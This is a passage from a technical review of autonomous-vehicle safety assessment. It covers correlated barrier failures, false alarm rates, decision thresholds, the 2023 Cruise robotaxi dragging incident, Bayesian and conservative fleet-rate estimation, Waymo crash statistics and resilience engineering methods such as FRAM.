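Published tests on real vehicles seem to be scarce. *REACT* (2025), a collision-avoidance paper, reports one with two Changan SUVs and a small electric car. The researchers staged conflicts at about 15 to 25 km/h, such as a car braking suddenly 15 m ahead or another cutting in from 10 m ahead. The risk values triggered prompts that depended on where the other vehicle was. The calculation can evidently run on a car with real sensors, but rehearsed manoeuvres at low speed can't establish how often a given risk value precedes a collision.

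Other recent studies rely on recorded traffic or simulation. *RiskNet* (2025) applies its risk model to recordings from motorways, junctions and roundabouts. The estimated risk rises as a car approaches a junction and falls after it has crossed. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026), the estimate for a car at a junction without traffic lights peaks at about the moment when its path conflicts most with the paths of two other cars. Correct timing does not show that the estimated values are accurate, because they could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

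*Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a neural network with labels that give only the relative order of risks, and tests it in the CARLA simulator. The network learns to rank dangers, but its rankings can't be converted to collisions per hour without further data. The labels cover three simple sources of risk, and the researchers leave large-scale data from real vehicles to future work.

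### One cause, two barriers

A hidden cause that disables two barriers completely can distort ReSonAte's estimate even more than the worn brake pads did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car's main controller relies on a camera and its emergency braking on a radar. With clean sensors, the controller fails in 2% of threats and the braking in 5%, so both fail in 0.1%. During 1% of driving time, slush covers the front of the car and blocks both sensors without any monitor detecting it, and both barriers fail in every threat.

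When engineers test each barrier separately, with the usual amount of slush, the controller fails in about 3% of threats and the braking in about 6%. Multiplying these rates suggests that 0.18% of threats end in a collision. The true share is 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%, six times as high. Each barrier's failure rate is correct, so more tests of the same kind would not reveal the error.

The running estimate is least accurate when the risk is highest. While slush covers the sensors, every threat leads to a collision, but the car still calculates a 0.18% chance of one. Improving one barrier hardly helps. If engineers halve the rate at which the controller fails when the sensors are clean, the true share of threats that lead to a collision only falls from 1.10% to 1.05%. A monitor that detects slush would help far more, as would a second sensor where slush doesn't reach.

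### Why most alarms are false

Many monitors produce alarms instead of rates, and most alarms about rare hazards are false even if the monitor is good. Suppose a monitor checks the road once a second, and a hazard is present in one second in 10,000. The monitor detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of the seconds without one. A million seconds include 100 with a hazard, so the monitor raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred is correct, and the car gets a false alarm roughly every 100 seconds.

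Test results can hide this problem. Hartsell and colleagues report F1 scores of 97% to 99% for their image monitors. The F1 score combines the share of faults that a monitor finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and this second share depends on how common faults are in the test. The monitor in the example would score 99% in a test where half of the seconds contained a hazard, but about 2% on the road.

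One remedy is to combine evidence from several moments, as Schneider and colleagues suggest for uncertain perception. If the car waits for two alarms in a row and the errors are independent, about half of the double alarms are right. But glare that confuses a camera in one second will probably still be there in the next. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of repeating, only about 2% of double alarms are right. Waiting also delays the response, and at 50 km/h the car covers 14 m in the extra second.

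### Choosing a response

An alarm with a 1% chance of being right may still justify a response that causes little disruption. Slowing down is often the least disruptive option. It takes effect quickly, and a drop from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the braking distance by 36%. A car can also widen its margins, for instance by leaving a longer gap in a platoon, though this takes up more road space. Changing the route helps the car avoid a flooded street a few minutes ahead, but not a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. A remote person may be able to interpret a scene that the software cannot, but the car needs a safe way to behave until they answer. Stopping can prevent most collisions ahead, but it may cause a rear-end collision if the vehicle behind does not expect it.

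To compare these options, a system can subtract the harm that a response may cause from the harm that it is expected to avoid:

net benefit = p × (harm avoided if the hazard is real) − (harm the response may cause)

where p is the probability that the hazard is real. The system then chooses the response with the largest net benefit, or carries on if none is positive. In this invented example, a collision counts as 100 units of harm.

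| | Slow down | Stop in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided if the hazard is real | 60 | 95 |
| Harm the response may cause | 0.1 | 2 |
| Net benefit at p = 0.1% | −0.04 | −1.9 |
| Net benefit at p = 1% | 0.5 | −1.05 |
| Net benefit at p = 50% | 29.9 | 45.5 |

The car should carry on if p is below about 0.17%, slow down between 0.17% and 5.4%, and stop above that. So it should slow down after a single alarm from the monitor described above and stop after two independent ones. A miscalibrated estimate leads to the wrong choice. For example, if the true probability is 1% but the car calculates 6%, it stops in the lane and does more harm than good. Designers also need to prevent the car from switching back and forth when p hovers around a threshold, for example by requiring p to fall clearly below the threshold before the car resumes normal driving.

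The rule needs probabilities that match real frequencies, and a Bayesian network does not always produce them. Arshadizadeh and colleagues simulated a platoon with six system states, each with a recommended action ranging from normal driving to hard braking. When all readings are normal, "fully safe" is the most probable state at 42%, but the two states that require immediate deceleration or emergency braking have a combined probability of 28%. A platoon with normal readings probably does not need to brake more than a quarter of the time. If the vehicles act only on the most probable state, they ignore that 28%, but if they weigh it by the harm of a crash, they will slow down almost constantly. The figures are more useful as scores for comparing situations.

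The harm a response may cause depends on the situation, as does the harm it avoids. Stopping is nearly harmless in an empty street but could be fatal on a level crossing. A system that incorrectly identifies where it is or what has just happened can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still choose a dangerous response.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made such a mistake in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's investigation and a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired. Exponent used data that Cruise supplied. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two documents and advised readers to assume that both present Cruise as favorably as possible.

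At about 9:29 p.m., the taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a red light. A woman was crossing the street on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The taxi's software predicted that she would leave its lane in time, so the taxi kept accelerating, from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was in the lane. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit her, the predicted paths already showed a possible collision between her and the Nissan. The software checked whether she or the Nissan would enter the taxi's path, but did not consider that they might collide with each other.

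The Nissan struck her at about 35 km/h and threw her into the taxi's lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her, when it was about 6.5 m from the point of impact. The taxi began to brake only 0.25 seconds before impact and was still travelling at about 30 km/h when it hit her.

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have stopped in time if it had requested braking when the pedestrian landed. It also concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her, since people take more than a second to react. Koopman argues that a high-risk situation was developing well before then, because she was standing in a traffic lane with a car approaching. On that view, the taxi is better compared with a driver who slows down on seeing her there. A risk estimate that included collisions between other road users might have given the taxi a reason to slow down too.

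According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software then chose between two fallback manoeuvres, pulling over or staying put, based on factors such as who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used by the collision software had only the woman's raised leg in view. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and classified a frontal collision as a side impact. It was designed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.

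The taxi was already in the outermost lane when it stopped. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. About a twentieth of a second later, the taxi moved off again and dragged the woman about 6 m at up to 12 km/h, while one of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs.

A much simpler check ended the manoeuvre. A monitor for the taxi's ability to drive detected that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others and treated this as a malfunction. Cruise had ranked such malfunctions in five levels, from a minor problem that could wait until the end of the day to one that required a quick stop in the lane. The wheel mismatch led to a stop about nine seconds after the impact, although the software never recognised that someone was under the car. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have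 continued for up to 30 m.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The components worked as designed, but they relied on a wrong description of the collision. The software had stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a person.

The decision rule suggests that the taxi should have stayed in its lane, even with the same sensors. Suppose that waiting there until a person has checked the scene carries an expected harm of one unit, and that driving off with somebody under the car causes 1,000 units. Pulling over is then justified only if the probability that someone is under the car is below 0.1%. The taxi had hit an object that it treated as a person and could no longer locate, so it had no grounds for putting the probability that low. Classifying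 the collision as a "side impact" discarded the remaining doubt, which would have been enough to keep the taxi in its lane.

Koopman recommends that after any collision a driverless car wait briefly for remote staff, and not move until it has established where every nearby person is, including anyone under the car. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving by then. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier incidents, in which driverless taxis had blocked traffic, may have encouraged this design. Stopping can also cause problems, as when a power cut in San Francisco left driverless cars standing in the streets. A designer who considers only those problems will set the threshold for moving off too low.

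Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and wrote an update that would have kept the taxi stationary. It estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would happen between once every three and a half months and once every three years. The review behind this estimate took about three weeks of simulations and searches through past driving data, and Cruise began it only after the collision had shown what to look for.

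## How does experience in service change the estimate of a fleet's safety?

Cruise had data from only one such collision when it estimated how often the flaw could cause another. As a fleet accumulates miles, engineers can improve such estimates by combining what they believed beforehand with what has happened since.

### Updating a rate

The usual calculation treats events as a Poisson process with an unknown rate λ per mile. Engineers describe their initial uncertainty about λ with a gamma distribution, written Gamma(a, b), whose density is proportional to λᵃ⁻¹e^(−bλ). Its mean is a/b, so it amounts to having already seen a events in b miles. If the fleet then has k events in t miles, the probability of that record is proportional to λᵏe^(−λt). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

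λᵃ⁻¹e^(−bλ) × λᵏe^(−λt) = λᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹e^(−(b + t)λ)

The result is Gamma(a + k, b + t), with a mean of (a + k)/(b + t). Updating therefore only requires adding the new events to a and the new miles to b.

The same rule works if b and t count activations of a barrier. Suppose engineers believe emergency braking fails once in 1,000 activations and express this belief as Gamma(1, 1,000). The fleet then records 20 failures in 2,000 activations. The new estimate is 21/3,000, or 0.7%, seven times the old one. It is below the observed 1% because the initial belief supplies a third of the total exposure. With 200 failures in 20,000 activations, the estimate would be 0.96%. Every car in the fleet can then use the revised figure in its running risk calculation.

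For the worst events, the record is often empty, and dividing zero events by the miles driven gives a rate of zero, which is too optimistic. Engineers can instead calculate an upper bound. The probability of no events in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives

λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above 3/n, a record with no events would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

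*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate of road deaths at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.2, a fleet must drive 3/0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than the average. If one person dies, the 3 becomes 4.74 and the requirement rises to about 395 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known version of this calculation, which gave 275 million miles for a slightly lower death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance (Strigini, 2021). The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so matching it is a modest goal.

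### The least favourable prior

The 3/n rule leaves out what engineers knew before the first trip. A gamma prior includes that knowledge, but engineers must then specify a whole curve when they may have grounds for only one or two points on it. With few or no events, the unsupported parts of the curve can determine the result.

Researchers at City, University of London, including Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo, developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) requires only two inputs from the assessor. The first is a prior confidence θ that the car's death rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The second is the lowest rate that is physically possible, given that tyres burst and engines fail. Infinitely many priors fit these inputs, and the method finds the one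 that gives the lowest confidence that the rate is below some limit p.

For a record without deaths, the least favourable prior has only two points. It puts all the confidence θ at exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining doubt just above p, because an unacceptable car with that rate is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is approximately

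θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, 69 million miles without a death give 95% confidence in the claim, compared with 275 million miles under the classical rule. With only 10% prior confidence, the fleet needs 476 million miles.

In the 69-million-mile case, driving raises confidence only from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would need no miles. The argument therefore depends on the evidence for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety monitors that back up the learned software and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the goal ε, however far the fleet drives.

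A single death changes the result greatly. To show a death rate below 0.41 per 100 million miles after one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a conventional flat prior. The assessor has not ruled out that a car meeting its goal is almost perfect, and such a car would practically never kill anyone. Under the least favourable prior, the death is therefore strong evidence that the car missed its goal.

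*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) addresses the more modest question of whether a fleet will get through its next period without a mishap. If engineers are 92% confident beforehand that the driving software has no dangerous fault, any amount of driving without a mishap supports 95% confidence that the next five times as much driving will also be free of mishaps. For a fleet of constant size, one year without a mishap therefore supports 95% confidence in five more.

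Fleet growth shortens this horizon. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving increases with the square of time, and one safe year covers only about 1.45 (√6 − 1) further years. Doubling production after five years cuts the horizon at that point from 7.2 years to 5.8. An operator can use such figures to decide how fast to expand.

Bishop and colleagues think that high confidence that software is free of faults is plausible for trucks in a mine, where simple monitors may be enough, but not for cars in city traffic. For such cars, the method suits only the first stage of service. The method also has no way to handle a mishap, which would destroy all the accumulated confidence.

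### What a pooled rate hides

All these calculations treat all miles alike. A hypothetical pedestrian detector misses 10 people in 9,900 trials in clear weather and 10 in 100 trials in rain. Its pooled miss rate is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%, but its miss rate in rain is 10%, fifty times as high. In a city where it rains for a fifth of the driving time, the same detector would miss about 2.1% of people, roughly ten times the pooled rate.

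Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, shows that pooling data across conditions can move an estimate in the wrong direction. In his invented example, five cars drive 500 miles without an accident under five sets of conditions. A pooled model's forecast accident rate falls. Popov's model keeps a separate accident rate for each condition and also updates how often each one occurs. The estimated rate in the worst condition falls from 6.6 to 4.7 accidents per thousand miles, but the expected share of driving in that condition rises from 10% to 23%. The overall forecast rises slightly, from about 2.3 to 2.45 accidents per thousand miles.

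This result depends on treating the 500 miles as a fair sample of future driving. If engineers deliberately sent the cars into difficult conditions, the change in the mix of conditions reflects the test plan and should not affect the forecast. Popov finds that even conservative priors can produce optimistic predictions when the mix changes.

CUBICS, a method Herd and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps a separate record of successes and failures for each situation, such as rain at night, instead of pooling them. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each success or failure among the records according to the probability of each situation. If the probability of rain is 80%, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the rainy record and 0.2 to the dry one. To get an overall figure, the method weights each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs.

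In a simulation of 5,000 cycles with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates converged on the true values, and the rare situations kept the widest uncertainty. The detector in their test on real driving images was YOLOv12, and the 10,000 images came from a collection called BDD100K. The results for people, in three situations and overall, were:

| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
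|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |
| All images pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |

The weighted overall estimate is also 65.3%, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of the pooled one. An engineer could use the separate figures to decide where to collect more data, or to keep the car out of fog until there are more than 22 fog cases. The separate figures are not failure rates for a car, because they count people in single images, whereas a moving car captures many images of the same pedestrian. They also count missing a distant person behind a parked van the same as missing someone directly ahead.

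Herd and colleagues also tested what happens when the software misjudges the situation, by moving up to half of the clear-day results into the records for snowy nights and foggy dawns. The snowy estimate, which had plenty of data of its own, rose moderately, but even small transfers visibly inflated the foggy one. They conclude that such errors mainly reduce the advantage over pooling, but their formulas suggest a more serious problem, because the wrong estimate can look better supported than the right one. If just 1% of the clear-day results end up in the foggy record, the estimate there rises from 25% to about 51%, while its uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030.

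As with ReSonAte's camera faults, many combinations of conditions have little data, so their estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption. Changing that assumption from pessimistic to optimistic raises the foggy estimate from 22% to 28% but leaves the clear-day estimate at 65%. CUBICS also gives old evidence the same weight as new and has no record for situations that nobody thought to list.

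### Indicators that can overturn a claim

An updated rate improves safety only if someone acts on it. To check whether a claim in the assurance case still holds, engineers can attach a safety performance indicator, which is a measured quantity with a threshold. For a claim that the car misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters in rain, the indicator might be the miss rate over the last month. If that rate crosses the threshold, the operator might restrict the cars to dry weather while engineers find the cause and revise the argument.

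Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases" in 2015. According to Herd and colleagues, the aim is to keep the safety argument valid throughout a system's life by monitoring the system in operation, finding gaps in the argument and updating it. Bishop and colleagues say that UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, similarly treats the safety case as a document that changes with feedback from operation.

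Lagging measures, such as crashes and injuries, record harm that has already happened. Leading measures, such as near misses or takeovers by a safety driver, are meant to give earlier warning. They accumulate much faster, but their link to harm has to be demonstrated. For example, a software update that makes braking smoother may halve the number of hard stops without preventing any collisions. Zhao and colleagues likewise reject safety claims that extrapolate a falling trend in takeovers.

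Often the quantity of interest cannot be measured during a trip. For example, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian generally does not register the error. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, suggest proxies, such as the disagreement between several neural networks processing the same scene, or the weather and time of day. These proxies are useful only if engineers have checked them against real detection failures.

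The records also need enough detail to distinguish a safety monitor's false alarms from the dangers it missed. Suppose a log shows only that the monitor failed four times in 50,000 decisions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even calculations that assume the worst about the missing details can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Classifying the failures takes work, because a safe outcome after the monitor has braked does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on their model of how other road users would have reacted.

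Crossing a threshold does not always disprove the claim. If a fleet is allowed one serious event per 100 million miles and has one in its first 10 million, this could be bad luck, since a fleet exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of it. The chance of two events is about 0.5%. A sensible rule might be to investigate after one event and suspend the claim after two. Some false alarms are inevitable when there are many indicators. If an operator tracks 100 of them and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by accident in a given month, about five will do so every month even in a healthy fleet.

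### The robotaxi crash record

Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that operates driverless taxis in several US cities, has supplied the most extensive crash statistics. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 7.1 million miles without a human driver with human benchmarks drawn from earlier research. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the results as an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. A larger comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The reduction relative to human drivers was largest for crashes between vehicles at junctions, and was also significant for injury crashes involving only one vehicle.

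Fair benchmarks are hard to construct. Robotaxi companies have to report even minor crashes to the federal regulator, while many human drivers never call the police after one. Human crash rates also vary with the type of road and vehicle. The 7.1-million-mile study corrected for underreporting, road type and vehicle type, but its results depend on those corrections.

Insurance claims provide a partial check because they don't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers overall and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

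*Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types. This method needs no mileage figures, so it can include every company that files crash reports, but it can't show whether crashes overall have become rarer. Its findings for junction and single-vehicle crashes agree in direction with the Waymo comparisons.

The evidence for fewer injury crashes is therefore strong, but 56.7 million miles can show very little about deaths. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths over that distance and have a 51% chance of causing none. Waymo reached 200 million miles in February 2026. Even with no deaths, that distance would only put the upper bound on its death rate at 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average. The national average is also a poor benchmark for taxis that drive mostly on city streets, since it includes rural roads and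 motorways.

A fleet with a good average safety record can still pose a specific danger. Koopman and Widen warn that automation may reduce total risk while transferring some of it from one group to another. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that the public would not accept a sharp rise in deaths among schoolchildren even if total deaths fell. Waymo's recall over its cars' behaviour around school buses concerned this kind of danger, which would barely affect a fleet-wide crash rate. Separate indicators for vulnerable groups could reveal it sooner.

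### Do old miles still count after a change?

The main objection to all these methods is that the fleet changes. A software update may introduce a new fault, and a new city may have trams, snow or different driving habits. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and that every version needs some driving on the road.

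Applied literally, this rule would make it impossible to show that deaths are rare. A fleet that drives 20 million miles a month and updates its software monthly would never have more than 20 million miles of evidence. The upper bound for its death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, more than twelve times the human average.

One reply is that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles the new version must drive under this assumption. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim in their earlier example. The new version needs no additional miles if engineers are certain that it is at least as safe, 19 million if they are 99% confident, and 170 million if they are 80% confident. The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the calculation for the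 old version started from 90% confidence that it met a very strict goal, whereas the new version has only the weaker assurance of probably being no worse.

Confidence that updates do no harm also needs evidence. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 300 comparable updates without a harmful one to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of them do harm. Simulation and regression tests, which check that old scenarios still work, can supplement that record. But Bishop and colleagues caution that the failure rate of learned software may go up and down after repairs without clearly improving.

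Another option is to count each old mile as a fraction of a new one. Insurers do something similar with credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies to driverless cars whose operating conditions change. Suppose a fleet had 50 injury crashes in 50 million miles in one city and then 4 in its first million miles in another. Counting the old miles in full gives an estimate of 1.06 crashes per million miles for the new city. Counting them at a tenth gives 1.5, and ignoring them gives 4. The choice of weight can therefore change the estimate almost fourfold, and someone has to justify it by showing how similar the two cities are.

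When a fleet moves to a new city, engineers can also keep the separate estimates for rain, darkness and other conditions and weight them by how common each condition is there. This assumes that each condition affects the car in the same way in both cities and that the list of conditions is complete. If only the new city has trams, for example, the old miles cannot provide an estimate for them. The approach is also little help after an update to the detector, because the update may change every estimate.

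Operators can expose fewer people to a new fault by releasing a change to a few cars first. Waymo, in an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes reassessing risks and readiness when it enters a new city or adds a new type of vehicle. But a gradual release reveals only faults that show up quickly. If an update caused a serious injury once every 10 million miles, the upper end of Cruise's estimate for its own flaw, a trial of one million miles would have a 90% chance of ending without a serious injury from the update.

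## What does resilience engineering say about people, and what is the evidence?

Fleet records mostly cover failures, such as crashes, missed pedestrians and harmful updates. Resilience engineers also study what people do on days when nothing goes wrong, because they think this everyday work produces much of a system's safety. If they are right, a company that removes the driver from a car also removes some protection that doesn't appear in crash records.

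### Everyday work

People rarely do a job exactly as the procedure describes it. Resilience engineers call the written version "work as imagined" and the real one "work as done". The NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis that measured this gap by comparing the tracks of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports with the published arrival routes. Only 12.4% of the flights stayed within a mile of the route and within 300 feet of its altitude limits. Some of the other crews may have been avoiding storms, but the tracks don't show why they deviated. The analysis therefore shows that departures from the plan are normal, but it doesn't show whether they make flights safer.

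The same adjustment can produce both success and failure. For example, pilots who are too high on an approach to landing often let the aircraft speed up as it descends, because flaps and landing gear can slow it again quickly. This usually works, but with a strong tailwind it may leave the aircraft too fast near the runway. An investigator who looks only at that flight may call the technique an error.

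Resilience engineers also treat people and machines that share a task as a single unit of analysis. Hollnagel and Woods developed this idea, the "joint cognitive system", after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Cruise collision shows why the idea is useful. The remote staff connected quickly and the software followed its design, but the taxi was able to move off before anyone could advise it.

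### Safety-I, Safety-II and the four abilities

Hollnagel distinguishes two ways of thinking about safety. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, and under Safety-II, when as many things as possible go right. The two are nearly the same if we only count outcomes. If one flight in 629,000 ends in an accident, the other 628,999 do not, so reducing the share of flights that end in accidents increases the share that don't.

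Investigators working under Safety-I start with an accident, try to find and remove its causes, and see variation in human performance as a threat. Those working under Safety-II study how people doing ordinary work cope with procedures that never cover every case. Holbrook and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary.

Hollnagel also divides resilient performance into the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. His Resilience Assessment Grid, first published as the Resilience Analysis Grid, is a set of questions about each ability. An organisation adapts the questions to its work, has staff rate the answers and repeats the exercise later to see what has changed. The examples in this table come from the pilots NASA interviewed, and the questions are ones a remote assistance centre might use.

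| Ability | Example from airline pilots | Question for a remote assistance centre |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Handing the flying to the autopilot to free time for other tasks | For which events do staff have a prepared response, and how soon can enough people act? |
| Monitor | Listening for stress in a colleague's voice | Which signs of trouble do staff watch for, and do these appear before any harm? |
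| Learn | Telling other aircraft and the tower about a bird strike | Do staff study successful recoveries as well as collisions? |
| Anticipate | Comparing the time a task needs with the time left | Who thinks about threats that have not occurred yet? |

Repeated ratings could show, for instance, that a centre has become worse at learning since it cut its training staff. But the ratings are still opinions, and better ratings do not show that there are fewer accidents.

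### Four meanings of resilience

In 2015, Woods distinguished four meanings of "resilience". Three are easiest to illustrate with the experiments in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), in which teams flew a simulated drone and photographed targets while equipment failed. The fourth applies over a timescale of years rather than minutes.

| Meaning | What it requires | Case |
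|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a disruption | A team handles one target poorly during a failure and the next one well |
| Robustness | Performing well despite a disturbance | A team handles both targets well |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching capacity when events exceed the plan | The photographer can no longer message the pilot, so sends messages through the navigator |
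| Sustained adaptability | Remaining able to adapt over a long time | The Torness power station keeps enough qualified people to support its risk software until it closes, as its inspector wanted |

Robustness and graceful extensibility are easy to confuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people in a remote assistance centre each need three minutes per request, so they can handle 200 requests an hour. The centre is robust to demand below that rate. At 260 requests an hour it is saturated, and the number of waiting cars grows by one every minute.

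A gracefully extensible centre would act before then. At 190 requests an hour, most cars still get an answer, but the staff have almost no spare capacity. The manager could call in supervisors or take cars off the most difficult streets. This requires people who can be spared and a manager with the authority to withdraw cars while the service still looks healthy. In Woods's theory, every unit has a limited capacity and will eventually meet events that exceed it, so it must be able to get help from neighbouring units.

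### How adaptation breaks down

Decompensation is one of three common patterns of failure that Woods describes. People or machines compensate for a growing disturbance until they have no reserve left, and then performance collapses. The San Francisco power cut is a recent case. Results can look normal until shortly before the collapse, so the better warning sign is that staff need more and more effort or time to achieve them.

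People and machines can also work at cross-purposes, when each serves a goal that is sensible locally but harms the whole system. The display reset on American Airlines Flight 903 is an example, since it guarded against implausible data but hindered the pilots. Conflicting goals are common in aviation. The pilots NASA interviewed described wanting a smooth approach when controllers asked for a steeper one to keep traffic moving. Pilots and controllers can negotiate such conflicts over the radio, which the crew of Flight 903 could not do with the display.

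The remaining pattern is continuing to use methods that no longer fit the conditions. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, mention NASA's failure to adapt to problems with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's boosters. NASA had found damaged seals after earlier flights but kept launching because those flights had returned safely. In January 1986, a seal failed after a very cold night and the shuttle Challenger was lost. A robotaxi company could make a similar mistake by keeping the staffing ratio from a quiet trial after expanding into a busy city.

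### Tracing variation through a task

Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), also developed by Hollnagel, to find failures that arise from ordinary variation. They divide a task into functions, which are activities that a person or machine carries out, and describe each function by six aspects. They then look for places where the output of one function affects another.

A small example is the control check, in which pilots move the rudder and other control surfaces through their full range. The crew must do this before take-off but may choose when.

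| Aspect | In the control check |
|---|---|
| Input (what starts it) | The crew decides that the moment is right |
| Output | The crew knows whether the surfaces move freely |
| Precondition | The controls have power |
| Resource | The pilots' attention |
| Control (what guides it) | The checklist |
| Time | Before take-off |

Taxiing and the pre-flight briefing affect the check because they determine how much time and attention the pilots have for it. Suppose taxiing usually takes four minutes, and the briefing and the check take one minute each. The crew then has two minutes to spare. On an empty taxiway, taxiing takes two and a half minutes, which leaves 30 seconds. A late change of runway can lengthen the briefing to two and a half minutes, which also leaves 30 seconds if taxiing takes the usual four minutes. If both happen together, the crew is a minute short and must either rush or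 ask for a delay.

Nothing has failed in this example, and each variation is common. Hollnagel calls such a combination of variations functional resonance. In a bow-tie diagram, the check would be a barrier with some probability of failure. A FRAM analyst tries to find out when that probability rises, and might recommend making it easier for crews to ask for more time.

Basic FRAM does not produce a probability, so engineers cannot use its results directly in a running risk calculation. The results also depend on which functions and links the analysts include. But the method could help engineers find shared causes that their risk model lacks, such as time pressure that weakens two barriers at once.

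### What NASA learned from pilots and controllers

Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots and 12 tower controllers, who had an average of 33 years' experience. They asked about specific events that had not gone to plan and derived 17 strategies from the answers, such as preparing an alternative plan or delaying a decision to gather information.

Ten of the 12 controllers said they showed resilient performance at least once in every session at their position, and a shift has several sessions. Nine said that at least once a week they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure specified. The sample was small, and the controllers had just heard a presentation on resilience engineering. The answers show that experienced controllers recognise this behaviour in their own work, but not how often it prevents harm.

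None of the controllers had described such behaviour in detail in an incident report, and they saw adapting as part of their job. The reporting forms do not encourage such descriptions either. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has 47 categories for problems and their contributing factors, but only four for how controllers responded.

The researchers also looked for the pilots' strategies in flight data. They identified where crews did the control check in 980 departures from Barcelona airport. No crew did it before starting to taxi, and 49% did it at the same right-angled turn. Pilots may choose that turn because their workload is low there, since the rest of the route is simple and they can probably see the queue for the runway. The flight data don't show whether this is the reason.

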